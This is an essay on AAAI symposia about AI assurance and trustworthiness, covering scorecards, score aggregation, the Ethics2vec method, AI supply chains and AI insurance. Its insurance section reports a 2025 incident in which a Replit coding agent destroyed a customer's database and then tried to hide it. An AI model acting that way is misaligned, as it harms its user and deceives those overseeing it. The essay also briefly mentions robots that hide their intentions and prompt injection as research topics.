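Engineers faced the problem of trust long before they tried to build ethical machines. London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, as Allen and colleagues recounted in 2006. Passengers doubted that the trains were safe and rail workers feared for their jobs, so human drivers continued to take trains through the stations. Engineers insisted that the automatic trains were safer than human drivers. If they were right, the public distrusted trains that were trustworthy. Allen and colleagues expected a good safety record to overcome some of this resistance, but thought most passengers would still prefer human judgement in a crisis.

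Researchers later began to study what a machine could do to affect a person's trust. The survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) calls the ways a system does this "assurances". It covers trust between people and intelligent machines in general, although part of the motive was to design unmanned vehicles that work with a human supervisor. It concludes that people in robotics, machine learning and human factors had been working on parts of the same problem without realising it, and that assurances were the least understood part of the relationship. Assurances can also do harm, for example if a fluent explanation persuades a supervisor to rely on a vehicle that is no safer than before.

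The first Fall symposium from this period with trustworthiness in its title was "Human-centered AI: Trustworthiness of AI Models & Data", in November 2019. Buettner and Waltinger reported in AAAI's magazine that it focused on data quality, technical robustness and safety. Explainable models, human trust and ethics were additional subjects. The practical aim was to get people to accept AI systems that guide decisions in real organisations.

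A year later, at a symposium on AI in government, researchers presented the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a tool for evaluating AI systems. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), which the US Department of Homeland Security helped to fund, turned the table into a method for designing trustworthy systems. Scorecards like this help buyers remember important questions. But a good score justifies relying on a system only if high-scoring systems fail less often, which someone has to measure separately.

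Symposia in the next two years covered narrower parts of the problem. dblp lists a 2021 meeting on the design, use and ethics of medical AI that works in partnership with people. In 2022, AAAI held one on machines that assess their own abilities. Such a machine could help its operator judge when to trust it by giving a warning before a task it was likely to fail. The warnings would have to be accurate, because a machine that overestimated its abilities would lead its operator to rely on it when they should take over.

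In October 2023, two of the Fall symposia dealt with trust. One was about teams whose members have different goals. Its first keynote speaker, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, discussed robots that hide their intentions and explanations that correct a person's mistaken beliefs about what a robot is doing. The other was Assured and Trustworthy Human-centered AI (ATHAI), and more than 50 people from industry, universities and government attended.

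ATHAI's organisers wanted AI systems to work safely, effectively and reliably, and developers to test them at several stages before deployment. According to Colter, Laird and colleagues, whose report covers the whole 2023 series, the opening panel offered some definitions of AI assurance but found that people in the field used the term inconsistently. A panel on testing was fairly optimistic, identifying gaps in current methods but suggesting that existing ones could be good enough if people followed them. A third panel, of experts from fields such as defence and healthcare, was more worried that nobody had set required standards or agreed on benchmarks.

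Missy Cummings of George Mason University drew lessons from self-driving cars. She said that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it, and warned that automation doesn't eliminate human error, because coding mistakes can replace driving mistakes. A test before deployment can catch some of those mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how a system will behave if its owner later changes or neglects it.

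Research papers had a small part in the programme. ATHAI's *Call for Papers* limited abstracts to two pages, which could present new research, preliminary results or a summary of earlier work. Authors presented 15 of them in two-minute talks, followed by a poster session. One poster described a mobile robot that can perform clinical tasks such as measuring a patient's vital signs. Two pages are enough to explain what such a robot does, but leave little space to show how often it gets a reading wrong or how its makers tested it. ATHAI is therefore better evidence of what worried researchers and officials than of which assurance methods work.

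MedEthEx illustrates how the question had changed. In 2006 its designers used ethicists' verdicts to judge whether it had learned the right rule. A hospital deciding whether to rely on it would also need to know whether two nurses give the same patient the same scores, and whether doctors would notice when the advice was wrong. The right rule would not guarantee good answers to these questions, and a program with a bad rule could still do well on both, since staff can enter scores consistently into a program that gives unethical advice.

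Testing matters even more for systems such as deep neural networks, which, unlike MedEthEx, have no readable rules for an ethicist to object to. This is one reason another ATHAI speaker, Fuxin Li of Oregon State University, worked on explaining how these networks classify images. Engineers can still measure how often a network fails, provided someone tells them what counts as failure.

ATHAI's organisers mostly looked outside the symposium for that standard. AAAI's *Assured and Trustworthy Human-centered AI (ATHAI)*, the symposium's web page, cites the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI as an example of what safe and reliable operation should mean. Relying on outside principles makes the engineers' task more manageable, but it leaves much of the ethics to whoever writes them. The remaining ethical questions came up at the symposium, where a panel asked how safe and effective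 is enough. Tests can estimate how many patients a clinical robot will injure, but people have to decide how many injuries its benefits would justify.

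## What have the ATRACC symposia found about assessing AI risk?

ATRACC began in November 2024, a year after ATHAI, when two research groups decided to meet together with AAAI's encouragement. According to the report on that year's series by Batarseh, Braunschweig and colleagues, one was an international community, mostly from Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It worked on assessing the trustworthiness of AI in critical systems and had held a Spring symposium in 2023. The other was a US group around the University of West Florida that studied AI risk in difficult settings such as security and defence.

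Forty people from three continents came to the first meeting, where authors presented 17 papers. Each paper had 30 minutes, including questions, compared with two minutes at ATHAI. The 2025 meeting had 38 participants and 24 papers, so authors probably made up more than half of the audience.

### Combining many scores into one

A factory checking whether an AI system is safe enough may receive dozens of test results. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, has tried to turn such results into an overall assessment. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), presented at the first ATRACC, describes the programme's approach and illustrates it with a method called RUM, for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. A robust system keeps working when its inputs change a little, for example when a photograph is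 slightly blurred. A system handles uncertainty well if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Monitoring means detecting inputs that the system can't deal with reliably.

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the programme, divides assessment into four steps. Assessors first arrange the relevant qualities in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root. They then choose a measurement for each of the lowest branches. Next, they convert every measurement to a scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (it is fully present), so that they can compare, for example, a response time with an error rate. Finally, they combine the scores.

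The last step is the hardest. The usual method is a weighted sum, which treats the qualities as independent, though often they aren't. If one system scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for monitoring, and another scores 0.6 for both, equal weights give each an overall score of 0.6. But an assessor who thinks robustness is worth little without monitoring might reasonably prefer the second.

In 2023 the team suggested using the Choquet integral, a formula in which the assessor gives a value to each combination of qualities as well as to each quality alone. If she values either quality alone at 0.3 and the pair at 1, the first system scores 0.3 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.48, and the second still scores 0.6.

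The 2024 paper used tropical algebra, a kind of arithmetic in which adding two numbers gives the larger or smaller of them, and multiplying them gives their ordinary sum. If the assessor uses the smaller number, combining 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.3, so a good score can't make up for a bad one. She can first add a weight to a less important quality's score, which makes it less likely to be the lowest.

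A single score can hide a lot, as the weights in Confiance.ai's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* (2025) illustrate. The protocol is for programs that inspect photographs of welds, and it uses a weighted average:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 |
| Robustness | 0.25 |
| Detecting unusable images | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Coping with new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Coping with gradual changes in the images | 0.05 |

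A program that scores 0.8 on everything gets the same overall score, 0.8, as one that scores 1 on everything except detecting unusable images, where it scores 0. The second program might approve a weld based on an unusable image. A program that failed completely on new types of weld would lose only 0.05 from its overall score, although handling them would matter most to a factory about to change its products.

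The total is also partly a convention, because Confiance.ai adjusted the weights and scales after a trial round so that a good program, with an error rate of about 3%, would score around 90 out of 100 on most qualities. This makes the scores easier to read, but a score of 90 doesn't mean the program is right 90% of the time.

By the second ATRACC, some of the same researchers were putting less emphasis on totals. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) described the method as a framework for a component's whole life, from specification to updates. They wrote that many of its new measures were "of non-aggregative nature", which presumably means that engineers should not combine them into one number. Their paper mainly announces a series of other articles, so it is weak evidence that the new measures work. But keeping the scores separate lets a buyer set a minimum for each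 quality and reject any program that falls below one.

### Inferring an agent's values from its mistakes

The welding protocol explicitly penalizes a program 3,000 points for approving a bad weld and 30 for rejecting a good one. Most users of AI systems never see such figures. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposed a way to work them out from a system's behaviour. Its aim was to recover the values implicit in a finished system, rather than to write values in as the designers of the 2005 programs had done.

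His simplest case is an agent that chooses between two actions, such as raising an alarm or staying silent. The agent gives each case a score and raises the alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off. It plots the true-positive rate (the share of real problems that trigger an alarm) against the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that do). At any threshold:

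average loss = false-alarm loss × false-positive rate × share of negatives + miss loss × (1 − true-positive rate) × share of positives

Bontempi assumed that the agent's threshold makes this average as low as possible. A tiny change in the threshold then makes no difference to the average, because the extra false alarms exactly cancel out the benefit of fewer misses. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

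slope of the ROC curve = (false-alarm loss / miss loss) × (share of negatives / share of positives)

If a program screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. If the slope at the program's threshold is 0.5, lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate rises by one percentage point would raise the true-positive rate by half a point. The program would then raise 99 more false alarms and catch, on average, half a patient more. If this trade is exactly break-even, half a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so one miss is about 198 times as bad as one false alarm.

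Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents. He gave each a different ratio of false-alarm loss to miss loss, calculated its best threshold, and estimated the ratio from the agent's results on test cases. The estimates recovered the differences between the agents. The test shows that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real systems, because Bontempi gave every agent its best threshold.

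Real thresholds are often not optimal. An engineer may leave one at a default value, or choose it to keep the number of alarms manageable, and the formula would still produce a figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Even a carefully chosen threshold can produce the wrong figure. Suppose the designers of the screening program worked with a hospital where 10% of patients were ill, and considered a miss 18 times as bad as a false alarm. They would choose the point where the slope is (1/18) × (90/10) = 0.5. If the program were equally accurate at a clinic where only 1% of patients are ill, and the clinic applied the formula to its own figures, it would get 198 instead of 18.

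Bontempi noted that moving an agent to a new environment changes what its behaviour implies. He imagined a self-driving car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, and was then used in the centre of Naples. In his view, an Italian driver who accepts the car's driving style implicitly gives human life less weight than its designers did.

This depends on his other main assumption, that accepting an agent means endorsing its trade-offs. The driver may not know how often the car fails to brake for pedestrians, or may have no better car to choose. A clinic could adopt a screening program because it misses fewer patients than the clinic's doctors do, and still want it to miss fewer. To find out what users endorse, someone would have to tell them about the trade-off and ask.

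Bontempi also extended the method to agents with a continuous range of actions, such as a car that chooses its speed. He simulated ten driving styles on a 250-kilometre journey with a four-hour limit, and compared how driving slightly faster would change the risks of an accident and of being late. Suppose an extra kilometre per hour raises the chance of an accident by 0.001 percentage points and lowers the chance of being late by 0.02 points. If the car's speed is optimal, an accident must count as 20 times as bad as being late. With a third risk, such as a speeding fine, many sets of weights would fit the same behaviour.

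Two of the printed formulas have errors, so anyone using the method should derive the formulas again. The formula for estimating the slope is correct only if the scores of positive and negative cases are equally spread out. The formula for the car adds up hourly ratios when it should divide one total by another, so if the trade-off stays the same for four hours, the result is four times too large.

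The method also requires more access than Bontempi implied. He described a user who records the agent's inputs, its actions and the correct actions. Those records give only one point on the ROC curve, and finding the slope at that point requires the agent's scores or some way to change its threshold. A regulator might be able to get the scores, and could then tell a developer what ratio the threshold implies and ask whether the developer intended it.

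### Tracing suppliers and insuring against failure

Scores and thresholds describe a system on the day it is tested, but the system may depend on dozens of organisations, any of which can later change its part. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, compared AI supply chains with those for food. If a batch of an ingredient is contaminated, supply records allow manufacturers to recall the right products. Users of AI systems seldom have such records, and may not know that they are using AI. For example, an update to a clinic's tablet might add AI predictions to the keyboard that staff use to fill in patients' records.

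Sheh and Geappen divided the supply chain into four components and listed the roles that people and organisations play in each. The table's questions are invented examples for a clinic that uses a language model to summarise appointments.

| Component | Roles | A question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Creators, hosts, aggregators, users | Did anyone train the model on outdated medical textbooks? |
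| Model | Creators, hosts, users | Can the company that runs the model replace it without telling us? |
| Program | Developers, integrators, hosts, users | Who wrote the instructions that the model gets with each recording? |
| Infrastructure | Developers, integrators, hosts, users | What happens to our recordings if the servers fail? |

An organisation can have several roles or share one with other organisations. Separating the roles helps reveal risks that a list of suppliers would not show. For example, a data aggregator may define a collection of web pages without storing them, and the hosts who store them may not know that the pages are part of a collection. A host who rewrites a page therefore has no reason to warn the people who train models on it.

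Sheh and Geappen used a broad definition of data that includes documents a system looks up while running and material users add to their requests. This is sensible because a wrong document can spoil a summary even if the model is good. Their taxonomy is meant for people with little knowledge of AI, and mainly helps them work out whom to ask. It doesn't estimate how likely a supplier is to cause a failure or how serious the failure would be. They also warned that risks from different suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to predict, so a clinic could check every supplier and still miss a problem.

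Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, argued that insurers are not ready to price these risks. She compared seven common types of insurance policy with 15 kinds of AI risk, and found that cyber insurance gave the best protection, especially against data breaches and security flaws. General liability policies covered little beyond direct physical harm. The worst gaps were for discrimination, harmful outputs and actions that AI systems take on their own. Policies rarely cover such actions unless they result from a security failure. As an example of such an action, Kenneally cited a 2025 incident in which an AI agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed a customer's database and then tried to hide what it had done.

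Kenneally also compared 11 security measures that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 AI threats, and reported an average gap of about 78%. This figure summarises expert judgements of how well each measure addresses each threat, not the share of losses that are uninsured or of attacks that succeed. Some of the pairs were never likely to match. Installing software updates promptly, for instance, does nothing about copyright infringement in training data. Kenneally called her analysis qualitative and hoped that later studies would use claims data, which are still scarce.

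Kenneally thought insurers could make AI safer by demanding precautions, as they had done in cybersecurity. Companies adopted multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much faster after cyber insurers began to insist on it. AI insurers might require human approval for critical decisions. But to choose good requirements, they would need to know which precautions reduce losses, and she acknowledged that the cyber industry has not agreed on this after at least ten years of trying.

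Insurers also face the risk that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer could at least see how many of its customers depended on the same model by asking them for the kind of inventory Sheh and Geappen proposed.

### What the participants concluded

The organisers' conclusions are more general than those of the papers. In 2024 they called for assessing both whole systems and their components, working with lawyers and social scientists, and adapting regulation as the technology changes. They also planned monthly online seminars from January 2025. In 2025, Braunschweig and colleagues asked whether established safety engineering can still provide formal guarantees for critical systems that contain AI. They wanted methods that not only explain a system's decisions but also estimate its uncertainty and set limits on its errors.

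One session in 2025 was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human goals and values. The speakers disagreed about whether anyone will solve it, but agreed that researchers should keep working on it. The organisers' report doesn't include the arguments on either side. Its example of work on alignment was Ethics2Vec, which could at most show people what trade-off an agent makes. Changing the agent or deciding which trade-off is right would be a separate task.

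The organisers also suggested that AI researchers use studies with human subjects to check claims about trustworthiness and the effects of alignment on people. This is probably their most useful recommendation, since software tests can't show how people respond to a system's errors. A study could also test Bontempi's second assumption by telling some users what trade-off an agent makes and seeing whether fewer of them accept it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI* (2026), a blog post from Kitware, where co-chair Brian Hu works, makes the same recommendation but also advertises the company's services.

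Two other symposia in the 2025 series dealt with related topics. Engineering Safety-Critical AI Systems brought together safety engineers, AI developers and experts from fields where people want to use AI but failures are dangerous. Its organisers filed no formal report. It shared two keynote talks with ATRACC, partly because a US government shutdown kept some speakers away. In one of the talks, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University presented a report that recommends collecting data on rare cases and training systems on as much variation as possible, so that they can detect when something is new.

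The other symposium, on safe and explainable AI for health, had ten invited talks and 31 short papers. Gangqing Hu of West Virginia University discussed language models that diagnose skin conditions from images. Giving the models a few examples improved their answers substantially, but the models remained unstable and less accurate than the best specialised image networks. Their results also varied with skin tone, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

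The organisers scheduled the third ATRACC for 5–7 November 2026. ATRACC's call for papers listed AI agents first among its topics. These are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The organisers invited papers on how to control agents, who is accountable when people delegate work to them, and what unexpected behaviour may emerge when several work together. Other topics included the misuse of tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a system reads.

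Agents make the earlier methods harder to apply. An inspector can test a welding program on a fixed set of photographs, but an agent's early actions affect which situations it faces later, so a fixed test may miss important situations. Supply chains also become less predictable. A clinic could list its appointment summariser's suppliers in advance, but an agent that searches the web can add new ones mid-task.
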